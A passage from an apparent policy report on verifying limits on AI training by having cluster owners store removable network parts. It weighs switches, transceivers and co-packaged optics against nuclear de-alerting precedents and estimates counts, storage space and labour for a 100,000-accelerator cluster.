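In a secret breach, delay alone adds nothing to the margin, because the 30 days of reassembly pass unnoticed and breakout and detection both come 30 days later. The signal alone adds 15 days. Only the two together give the full 45 days of the earlier example, because the alarm comes at the start of reassembly and others can use the delay.

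If a government instead announces that it is leaving the agreement, detection takes no time, and the separation adds its full 30 days even if nobody is monitoring the stored components. Fast detection cannot make up for a breakout that is too quick. In the earlier case of nine-day training, instant detection would only raise the margin from minus 26 days to minus 21.

The signal is most useful when it has only one plausible explanation. Heavy traffic inside an intact cluster might be forbidden training or an unusual but permitted job, and governments could spend weeks arguing about which. Carrying thousands of sealed switches back into a data centre is much harder to explain as permitted work. A clear signal can therefore shorten response time as well as detection time. For the same reason, routine maintenance should not require opening the store, because each visit would make the next one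 look more normal.

### Where the analogy fails

Missile launches and AI training runs differ most obviously in timescale. A missile on high alert can launch in about five minutes, so a 24-hour delay makes the process nearly 300 times as long. The same delay would lengthen a 90-day training run by about 1%. For runs of that length, only separations that take weeks or months to reverse make much difference. Under a limit so low that a large cluster could reach it in three hours, a day's delay would make breakout nine times as long, but 27 hours would still be too short for most responses.

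The owner's ability to replace the stored parts is a more serious problem. Bailey and Barish worried about hidden duplicates of warheads, which only a state with a nuclear weapons industry can make. The owner of a cluster can buy new optical transceivers, or stockpile them before the agreement begins. The delay is then the shorter of the time needed to recover the stored parts and the time needed to obtain and install substitutes. Karas's advice about missiles applies even more strongly here: inspectors should pay more attention to the machine that would receive the parts than to the storage site.

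The analogy also fails on cost, because a de-alerted missile sits idle while disconnected accelerators may still earn money by serving users. This makes separation easier for owners to accept, but harder to monitor. A heap of earth can show whether a missile has been left alone, because nobody has a routine reason to disturb the earth. But staff enter a working data centre every day to replace failed machines, and some of their deliveries could contain network equipment. The building also keeps its power, cooling and skilled technicians, so it does not lose readiness as an unused missile force might.

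De-alerting protects mainly against accidents and haste, so even a modest obstacle can help. A blocked silo door can still stop a president misled by a faulty radar from launching too quickly, even if explosives could clear it, as Bailey and Barish objected. Podvig could also do without verification, since each state benefits from preventing its own mistakes. An AI agreement has to work against a government that has decided to break it and may have rehearsed the reassembly, trained extra crews and tested the spare parts. The designer should therefore estimate the delay from the time a prepared violator would need. The closest equivalent to haste is a new government that orders a restart soon after taking office, and in that case the delay gives it time to reconsider.

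Separation is easier for AI than for nuclear weapons in some respects. Sandia National Laboratories' *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles* found that de-alerting was easiest to verify for missiles in silos, because monitoring them did not make them much more vulnerable. It was harder to verify for mobile missiles and submarines, whose safety depends on concealment. A declared data centre is like a silo because its location is already known. A reconnected cluster also cannot destroy a rival within minutes, so the incentive to attack first should be weaker than in the nuclear case, though each side would still have a reason to restart first.

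### A checklist for AI hardware

The table below adapts the criteria to AI clusters. For clusters, survivability concerns the computing each side keeps, because disconnecting a cluster does not make it easier to attack.

| Test | Source | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Karas | Would outsiders notice within days if network parts entered the cluster, whether from the store or from elsewhere? |
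| Significant delay | Sandia National Laboratories | Would a well-prepared owner need weeks or months to reconnect enough of the cluster for the forbidden run? |
| No spares or bypass | Bailey and Barish | Could the owner buy substitutes, or train over another network in the building? |
| Remaining capability | Karas | What could each side train on the clusters that stay connected? |
| Equal speed of return | Karas | Would all parties need about the same time to return to full-scale training, by any route? |
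| Expense | Karas | Can owners bear the cost of removal, storage, inspections and lost income for as long as the agreement lasts? |
| Fit with other limits | Karas | Would negotiating the separation delay caps on chips or training runs? |
| Security of the store | Karas | Could a thief, saboteur or rival state get at the parts? |
| Agreed return | Blair | Is there a procedure for lawful reconnection, so that others can tell it from a breach? |

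Visibility and the absence of spares should be strict requirements. Without visibility, the separation adds no margin against a secret breach. If a party has spare parts, the delay shrinks to the time needed to install them. Failing the tests of expense or equal timing is less serious, because negotiators can compensate with payments or by having one side remove more parts than the other.

The test for remaining capability should also be strict. Podvig (2006) argued in *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* that cutting the alert forces to about 500 warheads on each side would not reduce the risk of an accident, because Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike. A partial separation of AI clusters could fail in a similar way. If the agreement disconnected nine large clusters and left a tenth intact, the owner could train on the tenth, and its breakout time would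 include no reassembly.

Karas's more favourable result for missiles awaiting destruction suggests that separation would be easiest to agree on for ageing clusters that their owners already plan to use only for inference. These owners give up little by handing over a cluster's network, and have little reason to want the parts back quickly. Agreement would be hardest for the newest clusters, which their owners built for training and hope to use for training again.

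## Choosing the part to withhold

The checklist applies to a whole separation, but most of its answers depend on which part the owner gives up. A good withheld part should meet six criteria:

1. Training at scale needs the part, and nothing else in the building can do its job.
2. Permitted work, mainly inference, can go on without it.
3. Technicians can take it out and put it back without damaging it or the accelerators.
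4. Inspectors can count the units and tell one from another.
5. It keeps for years in an ordinary warehouse.
6. It is hard to buy or make, so the owner cannot simply replace it.

The criteria about use rule out most data centre hardware, because inference needs nearly everything that training needs. It matters less if a component is hard to count or store, since more inspectors or a better warehouse can make up for that.

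### Parts that inference needs too

One advantage of withholding transformers is that a cluster has so few of them. Patel and Nishball (2024) estimate in the SemiAnalysis report *100,000 H100 Clusters* that the computing equipment in such a cluster draws about 150 megawatts, which a handful of large transformers can supply. But a transformer of that size can weigh 100 tonnes or more and contains insulating oil, so moving one takes a crane and a special vehicle. Removing the transformers would also stop inference, and the owner could get around their removal by using generators.

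Cooling units have the same drawback. Chips that each give off a kilowatt soon overheat without cooling, whatever job they are running. Removing half the cooling units or half the transformers would limit how many accelerators can run, but not which jobs they run. The owner could stop serving users and use all the remaining power for training, which would then take about twice as long.

Power shelves are easier to handle. They convert the building's supply into direct current for the rack. In Nvidia's GB200 racks, each shelf holds six 5.5-kilowatt supplies and delivers up to 33 kilowatts, according to an Nvidia description reposted by Manuals.plus. The 72 accelerators in a rack can draw about 86 kilowatts, so each rack needs at least three shelves, and 100,000 accelerators need at least 4,200. Removing all the shelves would suit a complete shutdown, because refitting thousands of them takes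 much longer than closing a circuit breaker. For an agreement that permits inference, they are unsuitable for the same reason as cooling units.

Host processors are the general-purpose chips that start a server, load its data and pass work to the accelerators. Training and inference both depend on them. In many eight-accelerator servers they sit in sockets, so a technician can lift them out, though doing so can damage the fine contacts underneath. A GB200 board combines one host processor with two accelerators, so the owner cannot easily store the processor separately.

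Memory comes in two forms, and an owner can remove only one of them. The other, high-bandwidth memory, comes in stacks that the accelerator's manufacturer bonds to the same base as the processor, through thousands of microscopic solder joints, and seals with it in a single package. Pulling off a stack would break the joints and probably ruin the processor, and no data centre has the equipment to put a stack back. Withholding high-bandwidth memory therefore means withholding the whole accelerator, which also stops inference.

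Server memory, which the host processor uses, usually comes in modules that plug into the main board. An eight-accelerator server often has 32 modules, so 100,000 accelerators would have about 400,000. But a server will not start without memory, and leaving a small amount in place would hinder inference as well as training. Ordinary servers can use the same modules, so the owner could take replacements from any other data centre. Memory is also harder to remove in newer designs. Nvidia's *Data Center Architecture* lists up to a terabyte of low-power memory for the two host processors in a GB200 tray, and Nvidia solders this memory to the board.

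### Network parts

Training uses the network far more heavily than inference does, so withholding network parts can stop training while leaving much of inference running. The scale-up links should stay in place, because a large model often needs several accelerators just to hold its parameters. Scher and Thiergart point out that the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, cannot run at 16-bit precision on a server with eight H100s. Its parameters need about 810 gigabytes of memory, and the server has 640. The scale-up switches in many recent racks are also hard to remove. This leaves the scale-out network as the part to withhold, which consists of switches, transceivers, network cards and cables.

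A scale-out switch is a box that slides into a rack. Cisco makes a 64-port model that is two rack units (about 9 centimetres) high. Each switch has a serial number. Removing a switch breaks every path through it. Only a few companies design the chips inside, so switches are harder to replace than most other network parts.

However, the data centre has other networks, and some of them have to stay. Nvidia's *Network Fabrics* describes five in a GB200 cluster: the scale-up network, the "compute" network that joins the racks for training, a storage network and two management networks. Inference needs the storage network to load models. Nvidia's *Major Components*, the parts list for a newer cluster, shows two 400-gigabit storage links for each eight-accelerator server, with an eighth of the bandwidth of its compute links. Patel and Nishball reported that one major firm was already training across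 several islands over its general-purpose Ethernet network. Removing the compute switches therefore satisfies the first criterion only if the agreement also restricts the remaining networks.

Optical transceivers plug into the front of switches and into network cards, and a technician can pull one out without opening the machine. Their labels make them easy to identify. The label on Nvidia's *MMS4X90-NR 800Gbps, 2xLR4, OSFP, 2xLC-LC, 1310nm SMF, Finned Twin-port Transceiver* gives the manufacturer, factory, year and week of production, and a five-digit serial number. The module can be stored at −40 to 85 °C and 5 to 65% humidity. Nvidia gives the same temperature range for a newer module with twice the capacity. The main weakness of withholding transceivers is that many companies make them.

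Inspectors would also have to record the exact type of each module. The OSFP MSA's *OSFP Module Specification Rev 5.2* (2025), the industry standard for one common type of transceiver, defines two incompatible forms, one with its own heat sink and one that relies on a heat sink in the host machine. A store of the wrong modules would look right to a casual visitor, but the modules would not fit the cluster.

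One option is to remove only the transceivers at the accelerator end of each link. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes networks that OpenAI and Microsoft use for their largest training runs. Software in these networks quickly routes around dead links and switches, but it cannot route around a failed transceiver on the network card, because every path from that card runs through it. Removing one module per accelerator would therefore disconnect every accelerator from the scale-out network. The owner could fill the empty sockets with other modules, including any of the same form left elsewhere in the building, so this option works only if inspectors also control the spares.

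Network cards connect each accelerator to the scale-out network. In many older servers they are separate cards, usually one per accelerator, and removing them means opening every server. They can be counted and are hard to bypass. Some operators, including Microsoft and OpenAI, have used one larger networking module per server, which leaves fewer parts to remove. Cisco's reference design for GB300 racks has four network cards integrated into each compute tray, plus a separate card for traffic to and from the outside world. Removing the four integrated cards and keeping the separate one would suit an inference-only cluster, but the integration makes this impractical.

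Cables are the easiest part to unplug but the worst choice for storage. A fibre cable is passive glass with a connector at each end, and an owner can buy or make more. Fibre cables may also run 50 metres through overhead trays, and pulling them out would risk damaging them and the cables beside them. Leaving the fibre in place with its ends capped reduces security only slightly, provided that other parts are missing. Copper cables are sturdier but generally reach less than three metres at these speeds, so they matter only where a switch is in or beside the accelerators' rack.

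### How many parts 100,000 accelerators need

The standard layout for a large training network is a fat tree, in which layers of switches provide as much bandwidth between distant accelerators as between nearby ones. Suppose N accelerators each have one network link and every switch has k ports.

- Each switch in the bottom layer (a leaf switch) uses half its ports for accelerators and half for links upward. The layer therefore needs 2N/k switches.
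- The N upward links lead to a middle layer, which also divides its ports evenly. It needs another 2N/k.
- The top, or core, layer has no links upward and uses all its ports for the N links from below. It needs N/k.

The total is 5N/k switches. There are 3N links, with N between the accelerators and the leaf switches, N between the leaf and middle layers, and N between the middle layer and the core. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) gives the size of a completely filled tree as k³/4 accelerators, which is about 746,000 for 144-port switches. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would fill only part of such a tree, but the proportions still hold, so it would need 1,389 leaf, 1,389 middle and 694 core switches, or about 3,500 in total.

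Each of the 300,000 links has two ends, so the cluster needs 600,000 transceivers if every link is optical and every module serves one link. It needs 400,000 if copper connects the accelerators to the leaf switches. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, Lei and Dong, 2026) lists almost the same proportions for a network with 65,536 cards (N) and 64-port switches (k = 64). That network has 5,120 switches, which is exactly 5N/k, and about 393,000 transceivers, or 6N.

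The number of physical modules is usually lower, because many switches use twin-port modules that serve two links each. Nvidia's parts list, for example, covers a cluster of 4,608 accelerators with two layers of 144-port switches. The two-layer formula, 3N/k, gives 96 switches, and the list has 100. It also has 4,608 transceivers at the servers, 2,304 twin-port modules facing them (printed as 2,034, apparently with two digits transposed) and 4,608 twin-port modules between the switch layers. The total is 11,520 modules, or 2.5 per accelerator. A third layer would add one more per accelerator, so a three-layer cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 350,000 modules.

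| Network for 100,000 accelerators | Switches | Transceiver modules |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 144-port switches, single-port modules | 3,472 | 600,000 |
| Same, with copper to the leaf switches | 3,472 | 400,000 |
| Same as the first row, but with twin-port modules in the switches | 3,472 | 350,000 |
| Twin-port modules in the switches and copper to the leaf switches | 3,472 | 200,000 |
| Two layers of 64-port switches, each port split into eight | 4,688 | 250,000 with the same mix of modules as Nvidia's list |

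The last row follows the design that Araujo and colleagues recommend. It splits each accelerator's 800-gigabit connection into eight slower ones, each leading to a separate network, or plane. A 64-port switch can then serve 512 slower links, so two layers are enough for up to 131,072 accelerators. For the same bandwidth, this design needs three-fifths of the switches and two-thirds of the optics that a three-layer network needs.

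Real clusters can need more or fewer switches than the formula gives. Nvidia's published three-layer design for 9,216 GB200 accelerators has 512 leaf, 384 middle and 144 core switches, or 1,040 in total. That is 44% more than the 720 that 5N/k gives for the 64-port switches of that generation. Most of the difference arises because each leaf switch serves only 18 accelerators, all in one rack, although it has enough ports for 32. The same overhead would raise the figure for 100,000 accelerators from 3,500 to about 5,000. But Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that no one built full fat trees for large clusters, and they described a Meta network whose top layer had a seventh of the full bandwidth. That design would reduce the figure from 3,500 to about 2,300.

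An agreement should therefore use the formula to check an owner's declaration, and base the actual count on the cluster's plans and an inspection. It also has to define what counts as one transceiver. For an eight-plane network with 65,536 cards, Wang and colleagues list 2,097,152 transceivers because they count each 200-gigabit connection separately. If each module handles eight of these connections, the network has only 262,144 modules.

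The count should also include spares. Patel and Nishball assumed that each link between an accelerator and its leaf switch fails on average once every five years. With 100,000 such links, about 55 would fail every day. Operators keep replacement parts on site for this reason, so the storeroom of a large cluster may hold enough transceivers to reconnect a smaller one.

### Removing only some of the network

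Removing only the 694 core switches would save effort, but each group below the core would still have at least 5,184 accelerators with full-speed connections. By the earlier calculation, 16 H100s would take two years to reach a limit of 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 5,184 would take just over two days.

Removing the middle layer as well, for a total of 2,083 switches, leaves 72 accelerators on each leaf switch. The groups may be larger in practice, because many operators use a "rail-optimised" layout, which connects the eight accelerators in a server to eight different leaf switches. The fast links inside the servers then join eight groups of 72 into one of 576, which could reach the limit in about 20 days. An agreement with such a low limit would have to require removing the leaf switches too. If the limit were 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher, a group of 5,184 H100s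 would need about six years to reach it. Lucid Computing's baseline of 32,000 GPUs for three months implies chips about four times as fast, but a group of 5,184 of those would still need about a year and a half. Removing only the core might be enough under this higher limit, if the groups cannot work together over another network.

Removing a fixed share of the parts from every layer works poorly. In *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026) disabled 10% of the links between switches in a test cluster of 60 servers, and bandwidth fell by only 11%. In an eight-plane network, an owner who gave up seven planes would still have an eighth of the bandwidth. The removal should instead split the cluster into groups too small for the forbidden run, with no scale-out links between them.

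### Storage space and labour

A bare transceiver takes up about 30 cubic centimetres, so the more likely total of 350,000 would fill 10.5 cubic metres, and 600,000 would fill 18. If padded antistatic trays multiplied the volume by five, the 350,000 would still fit in one 40-foot shipping container by volume. But at 100 to 150 grams each, they would weigh 35 to 53 tonnes, so moving them would take two or three lorries. Switches are bulkier, at roughly 0.06 cubic metres for a 144-port model, and 3,472 of them would take up about 210 cubic metres before packing.

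No operator appears to have published how long it takes to strip a network of this size. The estimates below assume that it takes two minutes to remove a transceiver, cap it and its cable, scan its label and pack it. For each switch, they assume 30 seconds to disconnect and cap each of 144 cables, plus an hour of work to unmount, label and crate the switch with its transceivers inside. They also assume 50 technicians, each doing seven hours of productive work a day.

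| Parts removed | Items to track | Bare volume | Labour | Time for 50 technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transceivers at the accelerators | 100,000 | 3 m³ | 3,300 hours | 10 days |
| All transceivers | 350,000 | 10.5 m³ | 11,700 hours | 33 days |
| All switches, with their transceivers inside | 3,472 | 210 m³ | 7,600 hours | 22 days |
| All switches, plus the transceivers at the accelerators | about 103,500 | 213 m³ | 11,000 hours | 31 days |

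The results depend mostly on the time per transceiver. If joint checking by the owner and an inspector raised it to five minutes, removing all 350,000 would take 83 days. Labour would still be a small obstacle given the value of a large cluster. A bigger crew could also finish sooner, until technicians got in each other's way. These times cover only removal, and reinstallation involves further steps such as cleaning and testing.

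### Damage from handling

Dirt is a greater danger than breakage. The transceiver sends light through a tiny opening at the end of the fibre, which a speck of dust can block. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) lists dust among the causes of interrupted links in pluggable optics. According to Nvidia's instructions for its transceiver, 80% of link problems are related to dirty connectors. The instructions require technicians to fit a dust cap whenever no cable is attached and to clean both the module and the cable before reconnecting them. Static electricity can also destroy a module. Araujo and colleagues found that technicians repairing one link sometimes made neighbouring links fail temporarily.

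The damage rate for a mass removal is a guess. Khashab and colleagues say only that a "non-negligible portion" of the cables in a new cluster malfunction. Suppose that 5% of the 300,000 links fail when the owner first reconnects them. If dirt causes four-fifths of these 15,000 failures and cleaning fixes them, about 3,000 links, or 1% of the total, need a new part. If handling ruins 1% of the transceivers, the owner loses 3,500 modules. Replacing them would cost about $3.5 million at the prices Wang and colleagues assume, which are $450 for an 800-gigabit module and $1,200 for one with twice the capacity.

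A designer should not count this damage as extra delay, because a government in a hurry could start training before it had repaired all 15,000. In the test by Khashab and colleagues, the network kept nearly 90% of its bandwidth with a tenth of its links disabled. The cost falls mainly on an owner who obeys the agreement and later gets the parts back. The agreement should say who pays for broken modules, and should require the owner to hand over each broken one before receiving a replacement. Otherwise, an owner could build up spares by falsely reporting damage.

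### The parts compared

Switches are the best single component to withhold from most existing clusters. They are few enough to check one by one, inference can often run without them, and their chips come from a small number of designers. Where the links to the accelerators are optical, the owner should also hand over the transceivers at the accelerator end. Someone who obtained substitute switches would then need 100,000 transceivers as well, and storing the original transceivers adds only 3 cubic metres. Transceivers alone are a reasonable second choice if moving the switches is impractical, but there are about 100 times as many of them and replacements are easier to buy.

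The table below gives approximate numbers for 100,000 accelerators. The figures for network cards, server memory and host processors are based on eight-accelerator servers, and those for power shelves are based on GB200 racks.

| Part and number | Training at scale needs it | Inference can continue | Comes out undamaged | Countable and identifiable | Stores well | Hard to buy or make |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
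| Scale-out switches (3,500) | Yes, if other networks are restricted | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, but bulky | Fairly |
| Optical transceivers (200,000–600,000) | Yes, on optical links | Mostly | Yes, with care | Yes, but many items | Yes, if clean and dry | Partly |
| Separate network cards (100,000) | Yes, if other networks are restricted | Mostly | Yes, after opening each server | Yes | Yes | Partly |
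| Network cards integrated into trays (100,000) | Yes, if other networks are restricted | Mostly | No | Only with the tray | Only with the tray | Fairly |
| Fibre cables (200,000–300,000) | Yes | Mostly | Risky | Poorly | Poorly | No |
| Copper cables (up to 100,000) | Only where the first hop is copper | Mostly | Yes | Poorly | Yes | No |
| High-bandwidth memory (several stacks per accelerator) | Yes | No | No | Only with the accelerator | Only with the accelerator | Yes |
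| Server memory (400,000 modules) | Yes | No | Yes, if pluggable | Yes, but many items | Yes | No |
| Host processors (25,000) | Yes | No | Yes, if socketed | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Power shelves (4,200 or more) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Transformers (a handful) | Yes, unless generators replace them | No | Difficult | Yes | Yes, but very heavy | Yes |
| Cooling units (varies) | Yes | No | Difficult | Yes | Yes, once drained | Partly |

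## Racks and optics that do not come apart

Withholding switches or transceivers only works if technicians can take them out. In recent machines, vendors have made this harder by building copper links into the rack's backplane and optical converters into the switch chip's package. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have done this to different degrees, so which parts an owner could store depends partly on who built the cluster.

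### What slides out of an Nvidia rack

Nvidia has built three generations of its 72-GPU rack: the GB200 NVL72 of 2024, the GB300 NVL72 of 2025 and the Vera Rubin NVL72, due to ship in the second half of 2026. The newest weighs about 1.8 tonnes and has 1.3 million components, according to Nvidia, but technicians handle it as a few large units:

- 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs, two host processors and their network cards
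- nine switch trays, which carry the traffic of the scale-up network
- four cable cartridges at the back, which hold 5,000 copper cables and form the backplane, or "spine"
- power and liquid-cooling equipment

The compute and switch trays slide out. When a technician pushes a compute tray back in, its connectors plug into the rack's without manual cabling, and the technician only has to attach a coolant inlet and outlet, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. Circuit boards have replaced cables and hoses inside the tray, which Nvidia says cuts its assembly time from nearly two hours to five minutes.

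Older racks take more work. Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray*, from its GB300 service instructions, lists kits for draining and refilling the coolant, a nitrogen supply and a torque screwdriver. *NVLink switch tray replacement (trained technician only)* reserves the job for technicians Lenovo has certified. A shortage of these technicians could slow removal and reassembly, although a government planning a breach could train its own.

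### If the scale-up switches go into storage

In an NVL72 rack, the scale-up links between GPUs run through the nine switch trays. If all nine were removed, the four GPUs in a compute tray would have to exchange data through their host processors or network cards. A GB200 compute tray has about 750 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so the largest Llama 3 model would not fit in one tray at 16-bit precision.

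Large-scale training could continue, though more slowly, because the scale-out network would remain. In *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) put the scale-out bandwidth at 100 gigabytes per second for each GPU in a GB300 rack, compared with 900 for the scale-up network. Withholding only the scale-up switches would therefore seriously impair inference without reliably stopping training.

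Removing only some of the switch trays would achieve even less. Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin rack to keep running with several of them missing. If traffic spreads evenly, taking out three of the nine leaves two-thirds of the bandwidth. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would also have about 12,500 switch trays, compared with some 3,500 scale-out switches. Storing the trays makes sense only as an additional measure, when an agreement's limit is so low that one intact rack could exceed it.

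### The growing group inside the boundary

An agreement that exempts the scale-up network from separation has to account for that network's growth. Nvidia plans to connect eight racks of its next chip, Rubin Ultra, into a single scale-up group of 576 GPUs, using copper and optical links. A later system would have 1,152. If the agreement exempts all "scale-up" links, the largest permitted group could grow sixteenfold. The agreement should instead limit how much computing power may stay connected, whatever the vendor calls the network. The optical links between racks would then be the natural place to separate a larger group.

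Parts of the scale-out network are also moving into the rack. Another Nvidia design holds up to 256 GPUs in eight-GPU servers and connects them through Ethernet switch trays and a copper spine. Each switch tray has 32 front sockets for transceivers that connect it to the rest of the cluster. Removing these transceivers would isolate the rack but leave up to 256 GPUs connected inside it.

The recent Vera Rubin compute tray may make separation easier. Its eight scale-out network cards and a separate card for outside traffic all sit in modular bays at the front. If technicians can remove the eight cards without dismantling the tray, the owner could store them and leave the other card in place for inference. The remaining card can carry up to 800 gigabits per second, so it would need a bandwidth limit.

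### Google's mirrors and Huawei's transceivers

In the Google TPU pod described in *TPU v4* (2023), copper cables connect the 64 chips in each rack as a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, and optical links connect the cubes. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 chips, so 96 optical links leave each rack. They lead to optical circuit switches, in which tiny mirrors steer light from one fibre to another. If each pair of links from opposite positions on the cube goes to its own switch, 48 switches can join 64 racks, or 4,096 chips.

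A few optical circuit switches serve many chips, so there would be little to store, but the owner could bypass them by connecting the fibres directly, because the switches only guide light. The pod could then no longer route around failed racks, but it could still train. Turning the switches' mirrors away instead of removing the switches would not work either, because the mirrors can turn back within milliseconds. The transceivers at the racks are a better choice for removal, because ordinary modules might not work in their place. *Mission Apollo* (2022) describes the transceivers Google developed for itself, along with devices that send light both ways through one fibre.

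Huawei's CloudMatrix384 separates more completely. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 384 Ascend accelerators in 12 compute racks. The first layer of scale-up switches is on the circuit boards of the eight-accelerator servers, and the second layer is in four dedicated racks. Emptying those racks would split the scale-up network into 48 groups of eight accelerators. Every accelerator also has its own connection to a separate scale-out network, which the owner would have to give up too.

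Each group of eight could still do useful work. According to *StrataCL* (2026), an Ascend 910C accelerator has 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so a server with eight has 1,024 gigabytes, enough to hold the 671 billion parameters of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at 8-bit precision. But serving the model this way would be less efficient, because Huawei's preferred method spreads it over as many as 160 accelerators.

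Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the whole system uses 6,912 pluggable transceivers, or 18 per accelerator, compared with 3.5 in the typical large cluster estimated earlier. They explain that China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips, so Huawei connects many weaker chips with power-hungry optics. The system draws 4.1 times as much electricity as a GB200 rack and provides almost twice the computing power. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 GPUs in 2022 but dropped it as too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

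| System | Accelerators still connected | Parts to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 | 72 | Scale-out switches and the transceivers at the accelerators |
| Google TPU v4 | 64 | Transceivers, preferably with the optical circuit switches |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 8 | Second-layer switches, transceivers and the scale-out network |

The same rule could therefore affect the two sides very differently. Suppose both had to store every part that connects one group to the next. An American owner would keep groups of 72 Blackwell GPUs, and a Chinese owner groups of eight Ascends. Patel and colleagues rate an Ascend at about a third of a Blackwell, so the American group would have about 27 times the computing power. A limit based on computing power would instead let the Chinese owner keep 27 of the 48 servers connected.

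Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, also puts compute and communication hardware in separate cabinets, but on a larger scale. It has up to 8,192 accelerators in 128 compute cabinets, and 32 communication cabinets, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. Inspectors could easily find and count the 32 communication cabinets, but each compute cabinet has 64 accelerators, so removing the communication cabinets may leave connected groups of more than eight.

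### How co-packaged optics works

Co-packaged optics moves the conversion from electricity to light out of the transceiver and into the switch:

1. In an ordinary switch, the chip sends an electrical signal 15 to 30 centimetres to a transceiver in the front panel.
2. The signal weakens on the way, so a processor in the transceiver restores it. An "optical engine" then uses it to modulate light from a laser in the same module.
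3. In a co-packaged switch, the manufacturer places the optical engine beside the switch chip, in the same package. The signal travels only millimetres and no longer needs the extra processor.
4. Fibres carry the light from the package to connectors on the front panel, where the operator attaches the cables.
5. The laser usually stays outside the package, in a pluggable module that sends steady light to the engine through another fibre.

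Manufacturers keep the laser separate because it fails more often than the other parts and tolerates heat badly. In Nvidia's first co-packaged switch, the 144-port Quantum-X Q3450, 18 removable laser modules supply eight ports each. *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, by Lambda, a cloud company that installed one, describes the rest of the optical path as sealed in the package.

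Designs differ in how firmly they fix the engines. The Q3450 has them in detachable assemblies of three that plug into sockets around each switch chip. Nvidia solders them down in the newer Spectrum-X switches. Patel and colleagues report that each Spectrum-X package has 36 engines but uses only 32, because a broken one is hard to replace. Near-packaged optics is a compromise: the engine sits on a separate base close to the chip and can still be removed. *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges* (James, 2026) reports that analysts expect sales of such products to continue until the end of the decade.

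Co-packaged switches are in use, but only in small numbers. Broadcom, another American chip company, was the first to ship them. Lockwood's *Spectrum-X Photonics* reports that Lambda had the Q3450 in production by June 2026. In July, Nvidia was shipping Spectrum-X to selected partners and Broadcom was making limited deliveries of its Bailly switch, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship 10,000 to 15,000 co-packaged switches in 2026. At 3,472 switches per 100,000 accelerators, those would serve roughly 290,000 to 430,000 accelerators.

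Growth could be fast after that. The research firm TrendForce forecasts shipments of 62.9 million co-packaged and near-packaged optical engines in 2028 (EconoTimes, *CPO and NPO Optical-Engine Shipments Projected at 62.9 Million in 2028*). It expects the market to grow from about $100 million in 2025 to more than $39 billion in 2030. Low manufacturing yields and a shortage of packaging capacity could delay this growth, and Patel and colleagues do not expect Google to adopt the technology soon.

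### Could the laser module be the withheld part?

A co-packaged switch cannot send data through its optical ports without its lasers. Technicians can remove the laser modules without disturbing the switch. At 18 modules per switch, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 62,500 modules, compared with the 250,000 transceivers its switches would otherwise contain.

The main weakness is that substitutes may be easy to find. A laser module supplies light but does not handle data, so a replacement mainly needs the right wavelength, power and connector. The format already has an industry standard, ELSFP, and PIC Magazine's *Quantifi Photonics launches first PXI-based ELSFP solution* describes test equipment built to it. More suppliers are preparing to produce external lasers in volume, including a Dutch partnership announced in Optica's *Photon Bridge and PHIX Accelerate DWDM External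 Laser Sources* (2026). Lightmatter, an American start-up, claims two of its laser units could supply as much bandwidth as the 18 modules in a Q3450.

An owner could also cheat gradually. Two hidden modules per switch would keep 16 of its 144 ports working. Frequent laser failures would give every operator a good reason to keep spares.

Where the owner can remove the whole switch, withholding only the laser module is therefore too weak a safeguard. Removing the lasers could still be a useful first step, since technicians could do it within days while they prepared to remove the switches. The laser may matter more once manufacturers put optical engines beside the accelerators, because it could then be the only part of the optical link that can be removed without the accelerator. The agreement would then need strict control over laser sales.

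### What integration saves

Vendors integrate optics into switches partly to save power. An 800-gigabit transceiver uses 16 to 17 watts, while Patel and colleagues estimate 4 to 5 watts for the equivalent share of a co-packaged switch's engines and lasers. Lambda lists 3.95 kilowatts for the co-packaged Q3450 and 7 kilowatts for a standard switch. It calculates that in a cluster of 41,472 GPUs, the difference would free enough power for about 3,100 more.

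Co-packaged optics also appear to be more reliable than pluggable transceivers. Lambda counts roughly 655,000 transceivers in the switching network of a 128,000-GPU data centre, and any of them can fail. Meta tested 15 of Broadcom's co-packaged switches for the equivalent of about 11 months and found one failure per 2.6 million port-hours, compared with one per 0.5 to 1 million for pluggable transceivers. However, this was a laboratory test, and a failure that technicians cannot repair could disable 64 ports at once.

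Co-packaged optics bring modest savings across a whole cluster because servers account for most of the cost and power. Patel and colleagues estimate that co-packaged switches cut the total cost of a cluster with a three-layer network by 3% and its power by 2%. The savings rise to 7% and 4% if the switches have enough ports to eliminate a layer, but Nvidia also sells a 144-port switch with pluggable optics. Requiring removable optics in scale-out networks would thus cost owners a few per cent. Many operators already prefer pluggable parts, which they can replace quickly and buy from competing suppliers.

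The same requirement would be more of a burden in scale-up networks. At current speeds, copper links reach two metres at most, which limits a group to one or two racks. Connecting larger groups with pluggable transceivers would use too much power and cost too much. Patel and colleagues therefore expect co-packaged optics to have its greatest effect in scale-up networks. Banning it would keep scale-up groups small, which might further the agreement's aims but would make the largest models more expensive to serve.

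### Options for integrated hardware

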